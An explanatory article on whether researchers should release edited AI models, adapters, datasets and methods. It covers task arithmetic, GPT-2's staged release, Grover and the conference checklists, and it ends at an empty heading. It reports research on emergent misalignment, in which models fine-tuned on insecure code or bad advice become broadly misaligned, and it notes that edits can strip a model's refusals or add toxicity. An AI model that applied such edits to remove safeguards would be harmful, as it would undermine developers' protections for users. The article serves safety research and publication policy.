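# Publishing edited AI models, their datasets and their methods: what researchers release, withhold and say about it

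## What does an edited model consist of, and which parts can be published?

An edited model is an AI model whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, have been changed after its release. Researchers edit models to improve a skill such as solving maths problems, to remove a skill, or to study how a behaviour arises. When they write up the work, they decide whether to release the edited model, the data and code that produced it, or only a description. They give this decision and their reasons in the release statement, which is often a single sentence. How much they are giving away depends on how the edited model is put together, because some very small files are as useful to a recipient as the whole model.

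### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many successive layers, and predicts the next piece of text. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A mid-sized model has several billion of them, arranged in large grids (matrices). Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on their own machine, inspect it and change it.

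Few researchers train such a model from scratch. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most projects therefore start from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models "open source", though their developers usually withhold the training code and data. The model a researcher starts from is the base model, even if its developer has already trained it to follow instructions.

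Researchers usually edit a base model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The training program measures the model's error on a batch of examples, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Researchers can also merge the weights of several models or alter weights directly. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal activity when it does and does not show a behaviour, then uses a formula to calculate the weight changes from the difference, without any training.

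### The task vector

Subtract the base weights from the edited weights, one by one, and the result is a list of differences. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named this list a task vector and showed that it behaves like a portable object, which other people can scale, add to a model or subtract from it:

edited weights = base weights + α × task vector

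The number α sets the strength of the edit. Researchers usually choose it by trying several values on problems held back from training. A model with only four weights is enough to show the arithmetic:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.70 | −1.20 | 0.50 | 2.10 |
| Task vector | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
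| Base + 0.5 × task vector | 0.60 | −1.20 | 0.65 | 2.05 |
| Base − 1 × task vector | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1.10 | 1.90 |

Adding the task vector to the base weights with α = 1 gives exactly the fine-tuned model. Anyone who has both can therefore obtain the edited model with one addition per weight, without the training data or any further training. Subtracting the base weights from the edited model's weights recovers the task vector. If the base model is public, publishing the task vector amounts to publishing the edited model.

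Publishing the difference between an edited model and its base has a different effect from publishing the whole edited model only when the base is not public. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* describes such a case. Vicuna is a chat assistant that LMSYS made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared. LMSYS posted only the difference, called a "delta model", and warned that it does not work by itself and that users must add it to the original LLaMA weights. Only people who had those weights could therefore use the file to obtain Vicuna.

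Task vectors can also be added together. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on eight tasks and added the vectors in pairs; the combined models kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate specialists. With all eight vectors combined, the best result was 91.2%. In another experiment, they found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and tried adding each one's vector to their own text classifiers. The average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6. But the experiment needed no one else's data, and other people can likewise use a published edit to make edits its makers never planned. The technique requires the models to share an architecture.

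### Adapters

After full fine-tuning, the task vector contains as many numbers as the model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, that means a file of about 350 GB for every edit. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much shorter way to write the difference down. They freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W = W₀ + BA

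A matrix with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns has about 151 million entries. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they have about 98,000. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices this way, which cut the saved file from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred edited versions then take up 354 GB, including one shared copy of the original model, instead of the 35 TB needed for a hundred full copies.

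A small file of this kind is called an adapter. Multiplying B by A gives the full task vector for that matrix, which the user can add to the base weights permanently or subtract later to recover the original. An adapter is therefore a compressed task vector, and whatever is true of publishing a task vector also applies to publishing an adapter.

Adapters have since become very small. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, compute the strongest directions already present in each weight matrix, mix them using fixed random matrices, and train only a few multipliers that the whole network shares. Thirteen multipliers, 26 bytes in all, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems. The GSM8K gain was smaller in a second experiment, where the unedited model already scored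 88.2% and 13 multipliers added under four points, although the average over six maths tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1. The 91% came from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, while training on worked solutions reached 83% with an adapter of the same size. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five multipliers, and all the evidence comes from mathematics.

Finding such an adapter is also starting to take less computation. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) searched for the numbers by trial instead of using the usual training. Their program loads a candidate adapter, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next candidate. Across ten models from four families, the search matched or beat reinforcement learning for adapters of up to four numbers. It used about 30% as much computation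 as training and needed no more memory than running the model, so models of 7 to 8 billion weights fit on a single 24 GB graphics card.

An edit of 13 numbers fits in a line of text. If a paper includes those numbers and the method for regenerating the fixed random matrices, readers can rebuild the edited model even if the authors upload no weights.

### The separate parts of a release

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how complete a model release is, lists 17 components, including the architecture, final weights, datasets, evaluation code and checkpoints saved during training. Most decisions about publishing an edited model concern six parts.

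| Part | What a recipient can do with it | What the recipient still needs | After the authors withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full edited weights | Run, study, change and pass on the edited model | Standard software and enough memory; no training | Existing copies keep working |
| Adapter or task vector | The same, after adding it to the base weights | The matching base model, and the means to run it | Existing copies keep working, and small files are easy to store |
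| Training data | Fine-tune other models, including later and stronger ones; look for errors | Skill in fine-tuning, suitable settings, graphics processors | Existing copies remain usable |
| Code | Repeat the edit, check it, or apply it to another model | Data, computing power and some programming skill | Other people's copies of the repository remain |
| Written method with settings | Rebuild the procedure from the description | The most skill of all, plus data and computing power | Readers still know it |
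| Sample outputs | Judge what the model does; with very many, train another model to imitate it | Almost nothing to read them; data preparation and training to imitate them | Existing copies remain |

The framework's lowest class already requires the final weights, and its highest class adds the datasets. This order suits readers who want to reproduce the research. The lowest class already includes everything needed to use the model, so a release can be fully usable even if it contains little of what researchers need to reproduce the work.

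*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which is whether a component is available, from access, which is what people need to use it. It divides access into resources, technical usability and usefulness. A model too large to run on any machine its recipients own is released to them only in a weak sense. A good installation guide can widen access without any new release.

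The written method matters more than its place near the bottom of the table suggests. Most of the effort in an edit goes into finding which data, layers and strengths work, and readers can skip that search if the paper gives the settings. *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuning run behind one edit of Google's Gemma-3-4B cost about $16 and took about four GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), while all the reported experiments took about 290. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues withheld their code but called the method fully specified.

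### Irreversibility

A downloaded model is a complete, working copy that needs no further contact with its publisher. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for every user at once or switch it off, but a publisher of weights can't do either. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can delist a model, which stops many casual users, but that determined people can still get it from anyone who stored or re-uploaded it, and that nobody can make existing users install a fix.

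In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

Published files can remain available after a developer withdraws them, as happened with Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), a text-to-speech system. Its project page dates the release to 25 August 2025. On 5 September the company removed the text-to-speech code after finding that people had used the tool in ways at odds with its stated purpose. A user had copied the larger version's weights the day before. In 2026 a mirror, AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, still offered that 17.6 GB copy, along with the deleted code, which it had taken from a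 community copy of the repository. According to the mirror's notes, the original MIT licence, which permits free reuse, remains in force, and the model runs in about 8 GB of graphics memory once compressed.

Adapters spread in the same way. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models that recreate the likeness of real people, and gave notice before removing them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised an archive and moved more than 5,000 of them to another host. Many were LoRA adapters, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. These cases involve popular models, and an obscure research edit may never be copied. The researchers who release one can't find out, because a private copy leaves no public trace.

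### Edits that remove, add or unlock an ability

The contents of a release also depend on the kind of edit. Some edits remove a skill. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted task vectors from an image model and cut its average accuracy on the eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on an unrelated control task fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. The control matters because crude methods lower accuracy on the target task by damaging the whole model. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) therefore measures how far accuracy on a target task can fall while the model keeps at least 95% of its performance on the control task.

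A model that has lost an ability seems the safest thing to publish, since anyone who wants the ability can use the public base, but the vector used to remove the ability can also strengthen it. To make GPT-2 less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on toxic comments, which produced a model with 57% toxic outputs, and then subtracted the resulting change in weights, the vector, from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Adding the vector to the original instead of subtracting it produces the toxic model, so anyone who has the published vector and the base can make either one.

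An edit that adds an ability may give the recipient something that no holder of the base model had before. Whether to release it then depends on how hard it would have been to produce the same gain independently. That difficulty depends more on the data and skill involved than on the size of the file.

Other edits add no knowledge but change whether, or how readily, a model uses what it already knows. Sun and colleagues, who released their code, use such edits to make a model safer, more truthful or briefer in its reasoning. An edit of this kind could also do the opposite of making a model safer, by getting it to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. That could matter a good deal to a recipient who lacked the skill to make the change.

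Authors cannot always tell which of these they have done. The 13-number adapter takes up 26 bytes, far too few to hold the arithmetic and reading skill that GSM8K requires, so most of that skill must have been in Qwen already. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model may already hold the knowledge and that training may change only the style of answering, for example toward longer worked solutions. They also note that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems. The 15-point gain on the test therefore probably came largely from an ability that the base model already had but had not been using.

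## What are the arguments for publishing and for withholding?

The main scientific argument for publishing is that other researchers can investigate open questions only if they have something to examine, such as the adapter, the training data or the code. Morris and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether Qwen had learned anything new from their 13 numbers. The main argument against publishing is that the same files work just as well for someone who means harm, and nobody can recall them.

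### The case for publishing

Researchers test an edited model for the effects they expect. Publishing the weights lets other people look for effects the researchers did not expect, such as damage to an unrelated skill, and publishing the data and code lets them try to reproduce the edit. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang argued that AI research needs results outsiders can verify because the field has a history of broken promises. He also credited much of the field's progress to shared code, which lets researchers build on earlier work without reconstructing it first.

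Openness may matter more when the research is risky. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies and research groups, points out that publishing such research lets outsiders study how to reduce the harm and lets the public discuss dangers the researchers overlooked.

Publishing also widens access. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Crootof (2019) warned that closed publication favours large research institutions over small ones. A university group that cannot afford to train a leading model can edit an open-weight one for a few dollars. Speakers of less common languages may also benefit. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), people may be able to adapt open models to languages that otherwise have too few texts.

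These benefits require different files, so an author can accept the case for openness and still publish only some of the parts.

### The case for withholding

Researchers share an edited model so that colleagues don't have to make it themselves. For the same reason, a release can help someone who lacks the skill or money to make one alone.

Crootof adds that researchers can always release their work later but can never regain control of it once it is out. This difference favours caution when the risk is hard to judge, even though withholding too much delays the team and the people who would have used the work. However, Crootof also warns that a strict rule of caution would stop a great deal of useful research, because the harms of a new technique are nearly always hard to judge.

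Publishers of weights also give up the ability to monitor use and cut off abusers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record requests and close an abuser's account.

An organisation can abuse secrecy by exaggerating a danger to justify keeping something for its own commercial benefit. Crootof calls this the pretext problem. Authors can reduce suspicion of this by describing what the system can do and explaining why they are withholding parts of it, so that readers can judge the reasons.

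### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Both sides can make these arguments about almost any paper. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to identify what makes one side stronger in a particular case. They ask whether publishing a piece of research increases or reduces deliberate misuse of the technology, which depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. They leave out the other benefits of science, so research could increase misuse and still be worth publishing.

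**Would attackers have the knowledge anyway?** Attackers might discover it themselves, get it from other attackers or read it in another team's paper. Authors often say that someone else would have published the work soon. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should disregard that possibility, because if every team reasons this way, the field publishes everything. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" One objection is that a single team controls only its own paper, and that withholding something a rival will post next month prevents nothing. Estimates of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what exists without it, usually consider one release at a time, as this objection does.

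Attackers can apply published research only if they notice it, understand it and have whatever else it requires. By this measure, an adapter gives an attacker much more than a written method does. Research meant for defence can also help attackers. For example, they can test outputs against a published detector to find which ones it misses.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone differs for each part of a release. A new insight helps highly skilled people who had not quite reached it. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help people who can't pay for the training. Many edits cost very little to train, however, and Lei and colleagues reported a run that cost $16. Releasing the weights for such edits mostly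 spares recipients the need for know-how and searching.

The value of publishing to defenders depends on how much they learn from it. Reporting a weakness is valuable if a system has many hidden ones, but a warning adds little if there is a single obvious way to misuse a technology. The defenders are often large technology companies whose own AI researchers may well have found the problem first.

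**Can defenders find a fix and spread it?** Someone has to work on the problem, an effective remedy has to exist, and people have to adopt it. A website's operator can change the site for everyone, but a remedy that requires millions of people to change their habits may never spread.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research helps misuse more than protection in "a significant fraction of cases", and that this happens more often than in computer security. They call their analysis preliminary, and it relies on examples and reasoning rather than measurements of actual misuse. It is more useful for identifying open questions than for judging the field.

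### Why patching works better for software

Many arguments for publishing dangerous AI research come from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately, waits for a repair, called a patch, and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this often works because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to.

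The argument weakens if any of those conditions changes. For example, in 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing the locks by hand, building by building.

AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are even harder to replace than locks. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to give up. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but a company would have to monitor calls to use it, and would sometimes flag real people. It is also unclear whom a researcher should warn in advance. Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video,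 which exploits a vulnerability in human eyesight that no company is responsible for repairing.

A publisher also can't make people who have copied a model's weights install a repaired version. The problem is worse when the edited model is itself the danger, because an attacker sees nothing in it to fix. Any protection then has to come from somewhere else, such as a better spam filter.

### The staged release of GPT-2

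The argument over patching grew out of a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and had learned to predict text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would publish a paper, code for generating text and a much smaller model, but withhold the full weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI feared people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or write spam.

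OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that some other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted a "staged release", publishing progressively larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next.

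| 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; access to the larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a model agreement for sharing weights |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

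*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that the academic reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was mostly negative. Some researchers thought the model was nothing special and suspected that the company wanted publicity. EFF, a digital rights group, objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. Writing in The Gradient, Zhang accepted that misuse was a fair concern but thought the samples too incoherent to help a malicious person. Zhang compared fake text to photographs altered in Photoshop, which deceive people less once they know that anyone can make them. Zhang added that if OpenAI wanted a delay, it should commit to a release date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision. It argued that the comparison with Photoshop fails because fake media had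 never been so easy to make, and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model, but none had publicly released a full-size version. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a copy and planned to publish it, then decided against it after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show how easy the model was to reproduce. Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to imagine restraint across a whole field, and in this case it lasted about six months, until the Brown students released their copy.

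OpenAI's partners used the time to run studies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model, since the 774-million version was already public. Another partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. The detection program recognised about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% or more, and it acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

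When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff monitored public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. They found discussions of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no code for doing so, and the participants seemed to know little about machine learning. Moderately skilled programmers had built tools connecting GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, and these tools could be used for good or bad purposes. Staff could hardly observe criminal organisations or states.

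The lack of visible misuse has several possible explanations. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, as Zhang thought. The delay may have helped, since Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk of misuse to the press coverage in February, and that talk had declined by mid-May. Or capable people may have misused the model privately. OpenAI released no comparable model without a delay, so there is no way to tell from its experience which explanation is right. Still, its experience shows that a company can use a delay to collect evidence that informs its next decision.

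### Grover and the rules for sharing

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, used similar reasoning about attackers but reached a different decision. Their paper, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, presented Grover, a model designed to write fake news articles. People rated propaganda as more trustworthy after Grover had rewritten it. The largest version, Grover-Mega, had 1.5 billion weights and cost about $25,000 to train, plus $10,000 to collect the data, so a serious adversary could easily afford to build one.

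The team shared Grover mainly because it was also the best detector of its own writing. When shown a single article, a detector built from Grover-Mega correctly identified whether a person or Grover-Mega wrote it 91.6% of the time. The best detector built from another model was right 70.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers argued that if developers keep such generators private, defenders have little to build detectors with.

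Another of their experiments suggests that a smaller public model can give defenders part of the benefit while the largest one stays restricted. A detector trained on very few articles from Grover-Mega, the largest model, did little better than chance. When the researchers added articles from a smaller Grover to its training data, its accuracy rose to about 78%.

The Grover team published the code and the smaller models, and gave Grover-Mega to researchers who applied. More than 30 research teams received it, according to Rowan Zellers's *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). In September 2019 the team dropped the application form and let anyone download the weights, reasoning that several months had passed and that other large language models were by then public. OpenAI had instead staged its release by model size, starting with the smallest and moving up as it gathered evidence.

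Withheld model weights can leak before the developer decides to release them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

Zellers was dissatisfied with vetting applicants. It took a lot of time, and the team had made up the rules alone, so the next group with a dangerous model might make up different ones. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) was an attempt at common practice, based on two years of meetings with researchers and others. It makes six recommendations:

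- Researchers should report what their work contributes, why they did it, its possible consequences and how much computation it took.
- They should make discussion of those consequences a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review consequences early in a project.
- They should commend people who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should consider in peer review whether authors have engaged with the consequences.
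- They should set up a separate review for papers that raise particular risks.

All six concern how people reach a decision. None of them tells an author which files to withhold.

### A recent test: emergent misalignment

The benefits of publishing are easier to judge where other researchers have had time to use the material. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes and found by accident that the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and did not appear when the training code was secure or when the prompts presented the insecure code as teaching material.

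Turner and colleagues followed with three datasets of harmful advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. They used the datasets to make model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that Turner's team produced the fault in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Wang and colleagues made further sets of bad advice, including 6,000 examples each on cars, careers and education. Other groups have since trained models on all of these datasets, and their work shows how the datasets were useful.

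Reusing published data led to one correction. Soligo and colleagues had compared a model's internal activity during bad and good answers, and treated the average difference as a direction that represents misalignment. Models trained on different datasets had very similar directions, which suggested a common mechanism. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with both the advice data and the insecure code. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In the model Olmo, the medical and financial directions scored 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it behave worse. Li and colleagues also rewrote the medical advice as code, without changing its content, and turned the insecure code into advice. These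 format changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The researchers could attribute the difference to format because they started from the same examples as the earlier work. They also published their own code, data and fine-tuned models.

Access to the data also let other researchers run a study that a written description would not have allowed. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, estimated how much each of Wang and colleagues' examples contributed to the misalignment, then retrained models without some of them. A model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, and removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The most influential examples differed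 from model to model, so a developer could not compile one list of examples to avoid for every model.

There is also some evidence on access. For *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Haseeb and Tahir, two researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences, fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on each of Turner and colleagues' datasets. They looked for the attention heads, small components that carry information between words, that contributed most to the misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in every model. When they replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the base model's, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. The final test used only nine prompts. The result is also compatible with that of Li and colleagues, because all three datasets consist of advice and the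 mechanism may not extend to insecure code.

Other groups have used the datasets to work on defences. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests ways to prevent and reverse the misalignment. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six models on Turner and colleagues' data, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation, to test a tool for auditing models. Only one of the six became substantially misaligned, at a rate of 18%, which spoiled part of the audit but suggested that ordinary data can suppress the effect. No complete remedy exists yet. Paulo and colleagues cite a comparison of several training methods, none of which fully prevented the broad misbehaviour while letting the model learn its narrow task.

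Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria favoured publishing in this case. Developers did not know about the weakness and could cause it by accident, so the warning was very useful to them, and they can change how they train future models. Attackers gained less, since a model with this fault may still refuse a direct request for something harmful. However, a ranking of the most damaging examples, which a developer could use to clean a dataset, would also help someone who wanted to make a model worse.

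The case supports publishing datasets more clearly than publishing edited weights. Haseeb and Tahir, Li and colleagues, and Paulo and colleagues all used the shared examples to train their own faulty models, so they could choose the base model and vary the data.

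## What do conferences ask of authors, and what do authors answer?

Several of the main venues for machine-learning research now ask authors about the possible consequences of their work, as Partnership on AI recommended. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) also asks about the release of risky models and data. The venues leave most decisions to authors, so the effect of the rules depends on how authors answer and whether reviewers check.

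### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to attach a checklist of 16 questions to every paper. It rejects papers without a checklist before review. The questions cover topics such as reproducibility, licences, research on people and effects on society. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a justification of one or two sentences. Reviewers consider the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the checklists of accepted papers. A "No" is acceptable with a good reason, and neither "No" nor "N/A" normally leads to rejection.

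Item 11, the safeguards question, deals most directly with release. NeurIPS requires authors to say whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. It suggests requiring users to follow usage guidelines, restricting access or adding safety filters. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide and that many papers don't need any, and it asks authors for "a best faith effort".

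Taken literally, the first example covers almost every edited language model, because researchers usually start from a pre-trained model. NeurIPS can hardly mean that all of these are dangerous. But it does not define high risk, or say whether authors should judge an edited model on its own or by the risk it adds to a public base model. A team that slightly improves Qwen's arithmetic could reasonably answer that its model is high-risk or that it is not.

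The meaning of "N/A" is also uncertain. In the general instructions, it means that a question does not apply to the paper or that the information is not available. Under item 11, on safeguards, it means that "the paper poses no such risks". Under item 13, on new assets, NeurIPS defines it to mean that the paper releases none. Officially, then, "N/A" on the safeguards question is a statement about risk, and a paper can pose risks even if its team releases nothing, because it may explain how to build a dangerous model that the team has kept private.

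"Such risks" could also refer only to the risks of a release, in which case a team that releases nothing can properly answer "N/A". NeurIPS's separate guidelines page for the checklist, as it stood in April 2026, makes this reading easier, because NeurIPS asks there whether authors have safeguards in place, rather than whether the paper describes them. The page gives no special meaning for "N/A" under item 11 and makes the written justification optional. Two careful authors in the same position could therefore give different answers, depending on which page they read.

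Under item 10, authors state whether they discuss both the good and the bad effects their work could have on society. NeurIPS expects them to point out any direct path to a harmful use, such as using a better image or text generator for disinformation. Authors who present a general algorithm for training neural networks need not mention that it could help someone train a deepfake model faster. An edited model with a new skill resembles the better generator, while a general method for editing models is closer to the training algorithm. A paper that presents both resembles both examples. One possible remedy NeurIPS mentions is gated release, which means giving a model only to people who apply or accept conditions.

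### Controlled release and reproducibility

In item 9, authors confirm that their research follows the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. In this code, NeurIPS asks authors to control how people use released models that have a high risk of misuse or dual use (usefulness for both beneficial and harmful purposes), for example by having users accept a code of conduct before they get access. NeurIPS also asks authors to give enough information for others to reproduce their results, and to include with any release what outsiders need to examine it, such as the source code, software versions, weights and training settings.

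These demands do not strictly contradict each other, because controlled release concerns the model and reproducibility concerns information about it. The code lists source code, data, weights and a description of the computing resources as possible ways to provide that information. NeurIPS (2026) adds descriptions of the source code to the list in its *Main Track Handbook*, so authors do not have to publish the source code itself.

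With edited models, however, the information is often nearly as useful as the model, because most of the effort goes into finding data and settings that work. The checklist pushes authors to disclose both. Authors are asked for all the training details needed to understand the results, including how they chose the settings (item 6), and for the type of hardware, the memory and the running time (item 8). Under item 4, a paper that presents a new model should offer either access to it or a way to reproduce it, such as an open dataset or instructions for constructing one. A team that withholds its weights as a precaution is therefore expected to give readers a way to reproduce the model.

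NeurIPS also warns that a "No" on reproducibility in an experimental paper "will not be perceived well by the reviewers", but it gives no such warning about safeguards. An author who wants a paper accepted therefore has more reason to explain the method fully than to safeguard the model.

Authors can satisfy both demands. NeurIPS accepts access to a hosted model as a form of reproducibility, and it lets authors limit access to closed models, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to check the results. It also encourages authors to publish code and data but accepts a "No" under item 5, and reviewers cannot reject a paper merely for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark. Authors can therefore usually withhold the weights, data and code, but they have much less freedom to withhold the explanation.

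### ICML, ACL Rolling Review and TMLR

Other venues have borrowed from NeurIPS, but none of the three below has an equivalent of the safeguards question.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adapted its rules from the NeurIPS code. ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, applications or data, discuss them and explain their decisions. ICML strongly encourages authors to propose remedies where feasible. It does not expect a comprehensive discussion of risks from unforeseeable or speculative applications of a general-purpose method. That exception could cover many papers on editing methods, but it fits less well when the edit gives a model a particular skill with obvious uses.

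ICML has no rule of its own on releasing weights, though it refers readers to the NeurIPS code for a fuller discussion. Its reviewers can flag a paper under one of six categories. A reviewer who objected to the release of an edited model would probably have to choose "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", which gives weapons as its example. The example for the privacy and security category is data that could identify people.

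ACL Rolling Review handles peer review for conferences on language technology, including EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing). Its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* is based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. Question A2 asks authors whether they discussed any potential risks of their work. According to the guidance, they should consider dual use, and it suggests citing earlier work on remedies such as gated release. Question B3 comes closer to a rule on release. Authors who create data or models should specify the intended use and check that it is compatible with the conditions under which they obtained their materials. For example, nobody should use a model outside research if it was made from data that was available only for research.

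The checklist is more specific about reproducibility. Authors should report the computing budget for all their experiments, including those left out of the paper, and the best settings they found. ACL Rolling Review calls these settings "critically important for others to build on your work". Authors may answer "No" if they justify it, but those who systematically omit justifications or references to the relevant sections face rejection without review.

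The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) also adapted its guidelines from NeurIPS. It expects authors to discuss potential harms and ways to reduce them, without excessive speculation. If a paper presents a new attack on AI systems, TMLR expects it to offer defences or other remedies too, "as is standard in computer security". That standard may be hard to meet for attacks on open weights, for the reasons Shevlane and Dafoe gave.

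TMLR also recognises that real-world effects often come from the combined progress of many papers and are therefore hard to attribute to any single one. Each author can fairly say that one more paper makes little difference.

| Venue | What authors provide | What the rules say about releasing models | What can happen to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist of 16 questions | High-risk models need safeguards that allow controlled use | Request for changes; rejection in extreme cases; loss of publication status |
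| ICML | Discussion of risks directly tied to the work | No specific rule | Reviewers can flag it for ethics review |
| ACL Rolling Review | Checklist with a question on risks | State the intended use; gated release is one possible remedy | Rejection without review if authors systematically fail to justify answers |
| TMLR | Discussion of harms and remedies, where applicable | No specific rule; new attacks should come with defences | Request for changes; rejection in rare cases |

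### What ethics review can do

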